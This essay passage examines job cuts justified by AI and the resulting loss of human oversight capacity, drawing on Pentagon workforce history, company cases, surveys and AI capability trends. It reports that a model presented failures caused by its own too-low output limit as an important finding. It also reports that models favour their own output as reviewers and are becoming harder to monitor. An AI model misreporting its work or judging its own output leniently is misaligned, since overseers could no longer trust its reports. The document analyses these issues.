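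The government later rebuilt the staff who award contracts but not the agency that supervises them. Kelman's figures show the number of contracting officials across the government falling by 21 percent in the 1990s, then rising by 8 percent from 2001 to 2008 and by 22 percent from 2009 to 2015. Compounded, these changes put the total slightly above its early-1990s level. The Defense Contract Management Agency lost half its staff and then a fifth of the rest before growing by about a fifth, which by the same calculation leaves it at just under half its original size.

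Experience took longer to return. *Institutional Amnesia And The Neglect Of The Federal Acquisition Workforce* (2025), a commentary in the legal journal The Government Contractor, cites a 2007 advisory panel that found a severe shortage of procurement professionals with 5 to 15 years of experience. People with that much experience would have joined between about 1992 and 2002, when agencies were cutting staff and hiring few beginners. New hires needed years to gain the same government experience, so the gap moved up through the ranks as the workforce aged.

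Ten years after the fund began, GAO still found gaps in skills, especially for buying information technology. The Army had 22 percent fewer staff defining what it needed to buy in 2017 than in 2008. The 2025 commentary describes the acquisition workforce as smaller, more junior and in many respects less experienced than a generation earlier, though this is a judgment and is hard to reconcile with Kelman's total for contracting officials. But even by his count, the number of contracting officials didn't return to its early-1990s level until about 2015, fifteen years after the Inspector General's warning, and rebuilding didn't begin until roughly half of that time had passed.

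### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon lost about 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, or 10 percent, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). Defense One (2026) breaks the change down differently, into about 110,000 departures and some 30,000 hires. Most of the reduction came from a hiring freeze and two programmes that paid people to resign. As in the 1990s, the people who left had largely chosen to go. The law requires the department to study the effects before it plans civilian cuts, but GAO found that its components had done so inconsistently and that the department had no plan to learn from the results. The department agreed to make one.

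Some checkers were protected this time. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, for example, obtained an exemption from the hiring freeze for its contract auditors. But Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) reports that the cuts reached agencies that administer contracts, support audits and pay suppliers.

The clearest loss of oversight capacity was at the office that oversees operational testing, in which the armed forces try out new weapons in realistic conditions. The office gives the Pentagon and Congress a source of information outside the weapons programmes, which the Phoenix project lacked. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its staff and eliminate functions that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows its authorised civilian positions falling from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rising to 45 by January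 2026.

The office also cut its oversight list from 265 weapons programmes to 173, but the number of programmes per civilian position still rose from about three to almost four. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults had grown. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, and GAO describes a risk rather than an actual failure. If the 1990s are a guide, evidence of harm would take years to appear.

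The government was also rewriting its main procurement rulebook in 2025. According to the commentary on the acquisition workforce, offices that had just lost staff now had to learn new procedures as well. Their performance may dip, as a company's does when it installs new software with too few people.

### From contractors to software

A government that hires a contractor still has to define the work, judge the result and answer for it. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 1993 warning by Harold Seidman, a former budget official, that contracting out does not remove the need for public management but "only changes its character". The Pentagon increased its spending on services while cutting the staff who supervised them. It treated these employees as part of the bureaucracy it was shrinking, although their workload depended on how much work it contracted out.

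Delegating work to software also increases the need for checking. A claims office that automates half its claims may need fewer clerks, but somebody now has to sample thousands of automated decisions. Cutting every department by 10 percent would reduce checking just as the need for it was growing. That need can grow much faster than it did for the Army, whose workload took years to multiply, because a company can double the output of its software within a day.

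The credit card reform is a more encouraging precedent. The government removed advance review from small purchases, where a mistake could cost at most $2,500, and kept it for large ones. Some employees misused the cards for personal purchases, and Kelman recalls that agencies added new checks and kept the cards. Companies can likewise automate decisions where mistakes are small and reversible, check them lightly, and keep experienced reviewers for decisions where mistakes would do more damage.

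Software is also easier to check than contractors are. It cannot take a bribe, it can keep a record of every decision, and a company can test it on thousands of old cases before using it on new ones. The company might therefore need fewer people to check the same amount of work, although human supervision of AI has limits. Software has no exact equivalent of the contractors who stopped inspecting, but the employees who review its output may well become less careful if nobody reviews their work.

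Contractors are safer than AI in one respect. When the government paid companies for engineering work it used to do itself, engineers at those companies still practised the skill, and the government could hire them or pay another company to check their work. If software does a job everywhere, there may eventually be no such people to hire. More than fifteen years after the Inspector General's warning, the Pentagon had rebuilt only part of its workforce, even though people elsewhere still did similar jobs.

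## Job cuts justified by AI and what followed them

Thomas Davenport was consulting for Pacific Bell when it announced layoffs that its process designs could not yet justify. About thirty years later, in December 2025, he and Laks Srinivasan, cofounders of the advisory firm Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries to find out whether they were doing the same thing with AI. They reported in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026) that many companies were cutting staff because of what AI might soon be able to do.

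Work Forward's newsletter article *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes a breakdown in which 39 percent of the executives said they had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21 percent said they had made large ones. Another 29 percent were hiring fewer people. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they were actually using.

The press release for the full study, Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), gets its ratio by dividing the 60 percent of companies that cut headcount in anticipation of AI by the 2 percent that made large cuts after a system was working. But the 60 percent includes small cuts, and comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten to one. The published figures leave out companies that made small cuts after a system was working, a group that would probably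 include the most careful ones. Hoque, Davenport and Scade's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* describes the 60 percent as companies that had laid people off or reduced hiring, although the original breakdown covers only headcount reductions.

Ten to one is still lopsided, even allowing for the institute's interest in selling advice on getting value from AI. The 60 percent figure is harder to believe for companies in general. AI News (2026) reports on a study of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries by teams that included the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The study found that more than 90 percent of firms had seen no measurable change in headcount from AI over three years.

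The two surveys probably reached different kinds of company. Ninety percent of Davenport and Srinivasan's organisations said they were getting value from AI, so nearly all of them were using it. Company size matters too. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which also surveyed executives, found that larger companies expected AI to shrink their workforces while smaller ones expected modest growth. Expected cuts can also exceed actual ones, as in a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents reported much smaller reductions than they had predicted.

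Some of the cuts may have had little to do with AI. In *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI*, Davenport recalls several companies in the 1990s and 2000s that claimed to be reengineering but "were really just laying off people". He is not surprised that companies now do the same with AI, since layoffs are much easier than redesigning the work.

### How many cuts companies blame on AI

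The most quoted American count of announced job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the outplacement firm whose 1998 figures appeared earlier. The firm also records the reasons employers give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 692,510 announced cuts for January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reports the firm's latest figures for AI.

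| Period | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | Under 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers therefore gave other reasons for about four in five of the cuts they announced in 2026, though AI's share had more than quadrupled in a year. The monthly number of cuts attributed to AI fell by a factor of thirty between May and October, then recovered to about half its May level by November. AI's ability to replace people cannot have changed that much in those months, so the monthly figures reflect companies' announcements more than the technology. A few large companies can move the total, and so can a change in the reason companies think investors want to hear. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes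 that the count records employers' stated reasons and does not independently measure what drove each cut.

Analysts who examined the stated reasons for layoffs found that AI played a much smaller role than companies claimed. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, estimated that only 1 percent of layoffs in the first half of 2025 happened because AI had made employees more productive. In *Forget Layoffs*, Gartner judged that 79 percent of so-called AI layoffs were unrelated to AI, and that companies were mostly moving people and money into new lines of business.

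The count also misses reductions that nobody announces. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a similar tally by Goldman Sachs economists, who found 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg notes that the tally leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's model, which is meant to include such effects, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026. That is small for the US economy, but the losses fall mostly on a few kinds of work, such as customer service, marketing and graphic design.

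### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known company to replace people with AI and then change its mind. According to eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, it stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023. By May 2024 its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was helping with two-thirds of customer service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that shares in Teleperformance, a call centre operator, fell sharply after Klarna's announcement about the chatbot.

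In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a person. Three months earlier he had said that AI could already do every job that people do.

Klarna started a pilot in which people would answer customers remotely, in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber type of setup". Newswav's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* reports that two people had begun work in it. Klarna intended the pilot to eventually replace the few thousand agents it was paying outside companies to provide. It was therefore not a plan to bring back former employees, although many later accounts say Klarna dismissed its staff and then rehired them.

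Klarna's own staff remained smaller. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring the freelance service agents. *AI-led layoffs* (2026), a report by the outplacement firm Careerminds, says headcount fell from 5,500 to 3,400, though it also describes Klarna as rehiring. Within two weeks of the Bloomberg interview, March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* Siemiatkowski's clarification that he had not given up on AI.

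Klarna could correct its course easily because it had kept thousands of human agents through its contractors, and because customers who get poor answers tend to complain at once. It is also a better example of delegation than most, because the chatbot was already handling real requests when the company boasted about it, though the hiring freeze had started earlier. It is unclear how far quality fell. Careerminds writes that customer satisfaction dropped sharply but gives no figure. Klarna was also preparing to sell its shares to the public, which gave it a motive both to boast about the chatbot and to promise human service.

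### Block and Syndio

Block, an American payments company, eliminated nearly half its workforce in February 2026. Hoque and colleagues report that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI but described them as a bet on where the technology was heading. By his account, the cuts also corrected for hiring too many people during the pandemic. Block's share price jumped in response.

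Syndio, a much smaller company, has given a franker account of what happened afterwards. In *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*, Colacurcio (2026) describes how, as chief executive, she eliminated a number of roles in May 2026 while turning a consultancy and software business into one centred on AI. She also gave more responsibility and a quota to the employees she meant to keep, assuming they would accept because the job market was weak. Several resigned within a few months.

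In August Syndio rehired one of the people it had laid off, a labour economist with five years at the company, into a newly opened role. Colacurcio writes that institutional knowledge takes time to build and that companies may not see its value until it is gone. Her account comes from a column meant to draw a lesson, and one small company proves little, but U S West's office mergers had a similar effect.

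### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals in February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous year. More than three-quarters said their organisation had laid people off because of AI or similar technology. Asked whether they would do it again, 8.4 percent of respondents would change nothing, 41.2 percent would definitely do it differently, and 50.3 percent would make selective changes, such as cutting different roles. Careerminds combines the last two groups under a heading that nine in ten companies would rethink their AI layoffs, but those who would make selective changes might only have chosen different people to lay off.

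After paying to refill the roles, 30.9 percent of organisations lost money on the redundancies, 42.4 percent broke even and 26.7 percent came out ahead. These figures appear under another heading, which gives 75 percent as the share of organisations that found the redundancies cost more than they saved. More than two-thirds had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles they had cut, and 35.6 percent for more than half.

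Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, based on a survey of more than 2,000 hiring managers, states that "3 in 10 employers" cut positions after adopting AI and later added them back. Elsewhere on its website, Robert Half gives the figure as 3 in 10 of those "who eliminated positions". If, for example, 400 of 1,000 employers cut jobs after adopting AI, the first wording would mean that 300 of them (three-quarters) restored positions, and the second that 120 did.

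The second wording is more likely to be right. Robert Half used it for its Canadian survey, in which 34 percent of managers who had cut positions had to restore them or add very similar ones, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. The first wording would also mean that at least 30 percent of all employers had cut jobs after adopting AI, which other surveys suggest is too high. Customer service is among the kinds of work most exposed to AI, but only 20 percent of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced their number of agents because of it.

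Gartner (2026) published the 20 percent figure alongside a forecast that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire by 2027 under different job titles. *Predictions 2026*, from the research firm Forrester, forecast that half of AI-attributed layoffs would be quietly reversed, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Hoque and colleagues cite both forecasts together with the surveys and conclude that the figures are not outliers. However, the forecasts cannot confirm the survey results, and the analysts who made them had read much the same news as everyone else.

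All of these firms have something to sell. Careerminds offers outplacement and layoff-planning software, which its report recommends at the end. Robert Half, a staffing firm, earns money when employers hire, and Gartner and Forrester sell advice to executives. These interests don't make the answers false, and respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes. But the firms chose the questions and headings, which is a good reason to rely on the individual answers rather than the headings.

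### Where the 55 percent comes from

In August 2026 The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* credited Forrester with finding that 55 percent of employers regret laying workers off for AI. Forrester's public summary of its predictions contains no such survey. The number matches one in Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), which came out six months before Forrester's predictions.

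Orgvue, which sells software for planning organisations, commissioned interviews in February and March 2025 with 1,163 senior leaders at organisations with at least 2,000 people, or at least 500 in Australia and parts of Asia. Thirty-nine percent had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55 percent of those, or about 21 percent of everyone interviewed, admitted to "wrong decisions about those redundancies". That 55 percent may include leaders who thought the cuts were right overall but had dismissed the wrong person.

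Forrester probably repeated the 55 percent figure in the report it sells to clients, and journalists then credited Forrester. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* attributes the figure to Forrester and then cites Orgvue's survey as further support, so one survey looks like two. The figure does come from a survey, unlike the 70 percent failure rate for reengineering. But writers dropped its qualifications just as quickly, and it describes decisions that companies made by early 2025, with much weaker AI than they can buy now.

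### What happened to companies that cut

Gartner also surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. Companies reporting high returns on the technology were about as likely to have made cuts as those reporting small returns or worse results. The companies that used AI to make their employees more productive got the best returns.

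This finding is often quoted against layoffs, but if companies with good and bad returns cut staff at the same rate, cutting staff predicted neither success nor failure. The executives were also judging their own projects, and some may have been reporting on pilots too recent to have produced returns. Still, the result resembles what Cascio and colleagues found for American companies between 1980 and 1994, when those that only cut staff earned no more than the industry average.

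In a study from August 2026, Ma and his colleagues looked for a reason why job cuts might hold companies back. They combined millions of Glassdoor employee reviews with the financial results of American public companies and hundreds of those companies' announcements of AI investments and layoffs over five years (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*). Companies announced more AI-related job cuts as they announced more AI investments. Some cut jobs first to free up money for the investment.

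On average, share prices hardly moved when companies announced these layoffs, and in more than half of the cases the reaction was negative or close to zero, though Block was an exception. Employees' comments about AI, already more negative than the rest of their reviews, became sharply more negative after their company announced AI layoffs. Companies whose employees were more positive about AI were also more productive. Managers' tone when discussing AI, measured in about 10,000 transcripts of investor calls, had no significant relationship with productivity.

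Ma concludes that layoffs make people afraid to use AI and so cancel out the gains. The claim about fear is well supported, because sentiment fell after the announcements. The claim about lost gains depends on a correlation that could run the other way, since employees may like AI better at companies where it works. A more direct test would track productivity before and after layoffs and compare it with productivity at similar companies that invested in AI without cutting staff. The article also does not separate companies whose AI was already doing the work from those that only expected it to, which is the distinction that matters for premature delegation.

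### The start-up experiment

The best evidence for redesigning work around AI comes from a randomised experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Davenport quotes a second-hand version, in which start-ups that redesigned whole workflows earned 90 percent more revenue than equally equipped ones that used AI mainly to speed up single tasks. *Mapping AI into Production*, the working paper behind it, describes a slightly different comparison, between start-ups that were given information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI and start-ups that were not. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm received access to leading AI models, credits to use them and technical training.

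The firms that got the information found 44 percent more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Better management might have explained the gains in the studies of enterprise systems, but it cannot explain the difference here because the researchers assigned the information at random. This is stronger evidence than reengineering's supporters had in the 1990s that companies gain from changing their work and their technology together.

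Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical start-up may have gained much less than the average of 1.9 times. The researchers randomised the information, but each firm then decided how much to redesign.

The experiment offers little support for job cuts. The firms that got the information wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment than the others, but just as many workers. They grew faster without hiring proportionally more people, which is very different from dismissing existing staff. Start-ups also have few established routines to lose and seldom have experienced staff checking old work, so these firms could redesign without the main risk that an insurer or a payroll office faces. A large company applying the lesson would try out new uses for AI first, then see how many people they required.

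Procter & Gamble may be attempting something like this. Blumenfeld reports that in November 2026 the company announced plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Like Pacific Bell, it set the percentage well before changing the work, but its four-year schedule leaves time to slow down if the automation falls short. U S West slowed down in this way when it postponed most of its remaining departures.

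### What happened to the people who check

Almost none of this research measured oversight capacity directly. Careerminds came closest by asking why AI layoffs had not lived up to expectations. The most common answer, given by 54.6 percent of respondents, was that the technology needed more human oversight than expected. In Robert Half's survey, according to TechSpot, 38 percent of hiring managers had underestimated the need for human quality control. Both results suggest that companies planned for too little checking.

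Companies may also have lost people who could do the checking. In Careerminds' survey, 32.9 percent of respondents said that critical skills had left with the dismissed employees, and 28.1 percent said that the remaining staff could not fill the gap. Careerminds did not ask whether these were the skills needed for checking, and it did not report how many companies had both problems.

Suppose a claims team of 50 hands four-fifths of its claims to AI. The company keeps 12 people, ten to handle the remaining claims and two to review the AI's decisions. If reviewing properly takes six people, the team is four short. If it moves people from the remaining claims to review, a backlog builds up and customers complain. Otherwise, it can review only a third of the decisions it meant to. The backlog would probably lead the company to rehire, but the unreviewed decisions might go unnoticed for years.

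Surveys of regret therefore probably miss the worst losses of oversight capacity, because employers can only regret errors they know about. In the Careerminds survey, 21.4 percent said that AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational issues. Many of them may be right, particularly where the work was simple and easy to verify. But AccComp's managers would have given the same answer for seven years, while their accountants were losing the ability to tell whether a report was complete. To find out which employers are right, independent experts would have to redo a random sample of the AI's decisions and compare its error rate with the one before the cuts.

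About half of Careerminds' respondents said their organisation had refilled roles within six months, which is encouraging because many former employees would still remember the job. But if the forecasters are right that the jobs will come back under new titles, offshore or at lower pay, many of the experienced employees will not return. Their replacements may be unable to recognise a wrong decision in the caseloads they take over, and the surveys would still count the roles as refilled because they do not track who fills them.

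## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Tyson Heaton of the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes management methods modelled on Toyota's, expects AI to repeat the history of reengineering. In his account, factory owners in the 1880s replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else, and productivity barely moved. According to the economist Paul David, whom he cites, managers took about 40 years to work out that every machine could have its own motor and that they could lay out the factory to suit the work. Heaton thinks companies made the same mistake when they used personal computers to automate their paper processes, and are making it again with AI.

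He predicts that within two to four years many companies will admit that their AI spending has produced little. He expects consultants to then sell them process redesign under a new name, and the people doing the work to lose their jobs as a result. He blames managers who have lost touch with the work and so cannot tell which parts of it a new technology would improve.

Some of Heaton's evidence is weak. He relies on the 70 percent failure rate for reengineering, which began as a guess, and on a 2025 finding that 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profits. Companies ran those pilots with much weaker models than they can buy now. Heaton also expects job cuts to follow failed AI projects, but many companies in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey had cut jobs before their projects could succeed or fail.

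His explanation holds up better because it is about managers, whose incentives to follow a fashion and cut jobs early are much the same as in the 1990s. Staff replaced by AI presumably forget their old jobs as fast as staff replaced by a payroll package did, and their successors take as long to train. A different outcome this time would therefore have to come from the technology.

### AI keeps improving after the cut

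Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, went live without many functions, and each stayed missing until programmers added it. Enterprise systems generally changed slowly, partly because customised packages were hard to upgrade. But a company that delegates work to an AI model can often switch to a better one within months, without redesigning anything.

The newsletter Understanding AI describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this progress. METR estimates the longest programming task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a human programmer. GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks in February 2026, so the task length doubled about every five months.

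These are tasks that a model completes half the time. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's data in which the tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time are about a quarter as long. A payroll office needs a success rate far above 80 percent, so the tasks it can hand over unchecked are shorter still.

The pace has also risen, at least at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal company data and staff interviews, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

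*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Cutting jobs in anticipation of improvements is therefore more likely to succeed now than it was in 1994. Pacific Bell had to rely on its own staff and consultants to improve its process designs, whereas a company that buys AI can expect its supplier to deliver something better within the year. But METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers that a program or another model can grade, and much office work is less clear-cut.

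Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work, and a person would have had to find and fix each mistake. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks.

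*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, 17 points above October's best score, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

When an output meets 82 percent of the criteria, a reviewer still has to find the 18 percent it misses. Better AI may therefore save reviewers little time until its output meets the standard, and then the need for review can fall suddenly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The delegation was not premature, because Epoch handed over one task after seeing the model do it and was still hiring at the time.

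Constant improvement in AI also creates work that the old software did not. A payroll program that calculated overtime correctly last year will calculate it the same way this year. A company that changes its AI model every few months may get different mistakes each time, so its reviewers have to test each new model and learn where it goes wrong.

### Using AI to check AI

An enterprise system could reject an invoice that did not match an order, but it could not judge whether a claims decision was reasonable. An AI model can, and it can read every decision, while a human reviewer could read only a sample. Such review could reduce the need for expert checking faster than better first attempts alone would.

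How much a second model reduces errors depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose one model decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong, and a second model reviews every decision. If the second model catches 80 percent of the errors, 100 remain. But if both models misread the same policy clause, and that misreading causes 200 of the errors, the second model misses all 200. If it catches 80 percent of the other 300, it misses 60 more, so 260 errors remain.

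The company cannot tell from the reviewing model's reports whether the two models' mistakes overlap. An expert has to redo a random sample of the approved claims without seeing either model's answer. In a sample of 400, the expert should find about 4 errors if the mistakes are unrelated and about 11 if they overlap as in the example. At half an hour per claim, the sample would take 200 hours, an eighth of a working year.

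A company with a good AI reviewer needs far fewer hours of human checking, but the people who remain need as much skill as before and more authority. They have to define what counts as a correct decision, settle the cases on which the models disagree, and be able to stop the system when a sample of its work is bad. One junior employee assigned to read the reviewing model's summary can't do this.

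Epoch's tests include mistakes that a second model might easily approve. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who had run such experiments would suspect the limit, but anyone reading only the write-up would see an interesting result. In November Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, a bias that makes them worse reviewers.

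*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models are becoming harder to monitor.

Human checkers have limits too. Margondai and colleagues report that in experiments a person working with an AI system often did worse than the better of the two alone, usually because people accepted the AI's answer automatically. Most of those experiments used simple systems that predate current models. Still, reviewers who approve everything do very little of the checking the company pays for.

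### When AI can do the checkers' job

The systems of the 1990s mostly took over paperwork. Even the expert system at Mutual Benefit Life left difficult applications to senior staff, who kept practising their judgement because the company still needed it every day.

AI is now close to doing that work too. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Anthropic's newest model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

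They are probably also harder to catch. A reviewer who knows little about the job can learn to check whether a cited document exists, but it takes someone who has decided claims to notice that a well-argued decision gives too little weight to one medical report. When Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graph for Epoch, the problem was easy to see because a designer had made a clean, simple one for the same task. Without the designer's version, Epoch might have thought the cluttered graph was about as good as could be expected.

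If a company gives AI both the work and the review, nobody there practises either. A reengineered insurer that dismissed too many clerks could still ask its underwriters what had gone wrong. With AI, one round of cuts can remove both the clerks and the underwriters, and the board might consider this a consistent plan.

Some of the checkers' work will still become unnecessary. Margondai and colleagues found that AI overtook experts on many bounded, well-specified tasks, usually within a year or two of being far behind. On such tasks, a human reviewer who overrules the AI may introduce more errors than she removes. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should move towards specifying work, verifying it and overseeing the systems that do it. They find experimental support for this shift but hardly any sign of it yet in labour-market data.

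### The same few suppliers

The leading models come from very few companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the October leaders on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Enterprise software also came mostly from a few vendors, but it did not make decisions. Every company that bought a package from SAP still employed people who could tell when a supplier's prices looked wrong. A company that had cut too many such people could usually hire from a competitor, as U S West hired staff in 1995.

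Rehiring may be harder if many companies hand the same work to AI at about the same time. Suppose ten insurers each employ 50 claims experts. If one insurer dismisses 30 and regrets it, it has to attract one in fifteen of the 450 experts at the other nine. If all ten dismiss 30 and regret it, they have to rehire the same 300 people they dismissed. If a fifth of those people have retired or changed careers, 60 posts will stay empty, however much the insurers pay, until somebody trains new experts.

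A shared model could also lead many firms to regret delegating work at the same time. If ten insurers use one model and it applies a new regulation incorrectly, all ten will need experienced reviewers in the same few weeks. Using a second supplier helps, provided its model does not make the same mistake.

This danger has not shown up yet, although no survey has asked whether companies are failing to rehire because their competitors have cut the same jobs. About half of the respondents in the Careerminds survey had refilled roles within six months. More than 90 percent of firms in the four-country study reported no measurable effect of AI on headcount, so most experienced people are still employed. The pool of experienced people would shrink only if many more companies made deep cuts, but a company planning cuts has little way of knowing how many others are planning the same.

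### How long a checking gap would last

Better AI and AI reviewers shrink the need for expert checking, while an early cut shrinks the supply. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a company's AI system produces 100 units of work a year that need an expert's check, and its experts can just manage 100. The company then cuts them to a capacity of 40, expecting the need to halve every year. After t years, the work needing a check is

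W(t) = 100 × 2^(−t)

The gap closes when W falls to 40, which takes 1.32 years, or about 16 months. Until then, some work goes unchecked. The total is the area between the falling curve and the line at 40:

(100 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 0.4) − 40 × 1.32 ≈ 34 units

That is about four months of the original load. If the volume of delegated work doubles every year while the share needing a check halves, W stays at 100, and 60 of every 100 units go unchecked for as long as both trends continue.

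| Need for expert checks | Gap closes after | Work left unchecked, in months of the original load |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every six months | 8 months | 2 |
| Halves every year | 16 months | 4 |
| Halves every year after a first year with no fall | 28 months | 11 |
| Halves every two years | 32 months | 8 |
| Halves every year, volume grows 50 percent a year | 38 months | 10 |
| Halves every year, volume doubles every year | Never | 7 more each year |

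These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast the need for checking falls in an office. METR's figures describe what models can do, and Epoch's results suggest that the need for checking may stay high for a time and then drop, as in the row with no fall in the first year. The volume of work matters as much as the quality of the AI, and companies tend to do more of anything that becomes cheap.

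Once the gap closes, the experts have spare time to review the work they missed. In the basic case, they would catch up about 39 months after the cut. By then, some customers would have lived with a wrong decision for more than three years.

The company will also find it hard to know where it is on this curve, because its own experts measure how much checking is needed. If they can check only 40 units, they may choose the 40 that are quickest to check, find few errors, and give management reason to believe that the need for checking has already fallen.

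### How fast each kind of loss happens

A company loses expertise at very different speeds, and only some of them matter within a 16-month gap.

| Loss | Speed | Effect on a 16-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Immediate | Opens it |
| Fading skill among those who stay | Months to a few years | Makes it longer |
| Fewer senior people in the whole industry | Decades | Almost none |

Layoffs do their damage on the day people leave, so they are the only one of these losses that happens faster than AI improves. Skills fade about as fast as AI improves, though the evidence on their speed ranges from a disputed decline within three months among Polish doctors to no lasting loss among Norwegian doctors. If the remaining experts mostly watch the system and become 20 percent less effective each year, the gap in the basic case closes after 23 months instead of 16, and five months of work goes unchecked.

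The senior workforce changes so slowly that a hiring gap of a year or two barely reduces it. At the current shortfall in hiring young Americans into occupations exposed to AI, an industry would lose about 6 percent of its experts in ten years. Nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then. The missing experts will not matter for checking if AI needs no human checkers, but they will if it stalls just short of that point, because this loss is the slowest to repair as well as the slowest to develop. Laid-off staff can return within months if they are willing, but AccComp's accountants took about two years to relearn their work, and the Pentagon was still rebuilding its acquisition workforce more than fifteen years after its auditors' warning.

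### The case for cutting early

A company that cuts staff early can argue that AI's work will soon need no checking. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains why AI progress might become much faster still. She starts from the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. AI capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods, so if better methods alone caused the doubling, they must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

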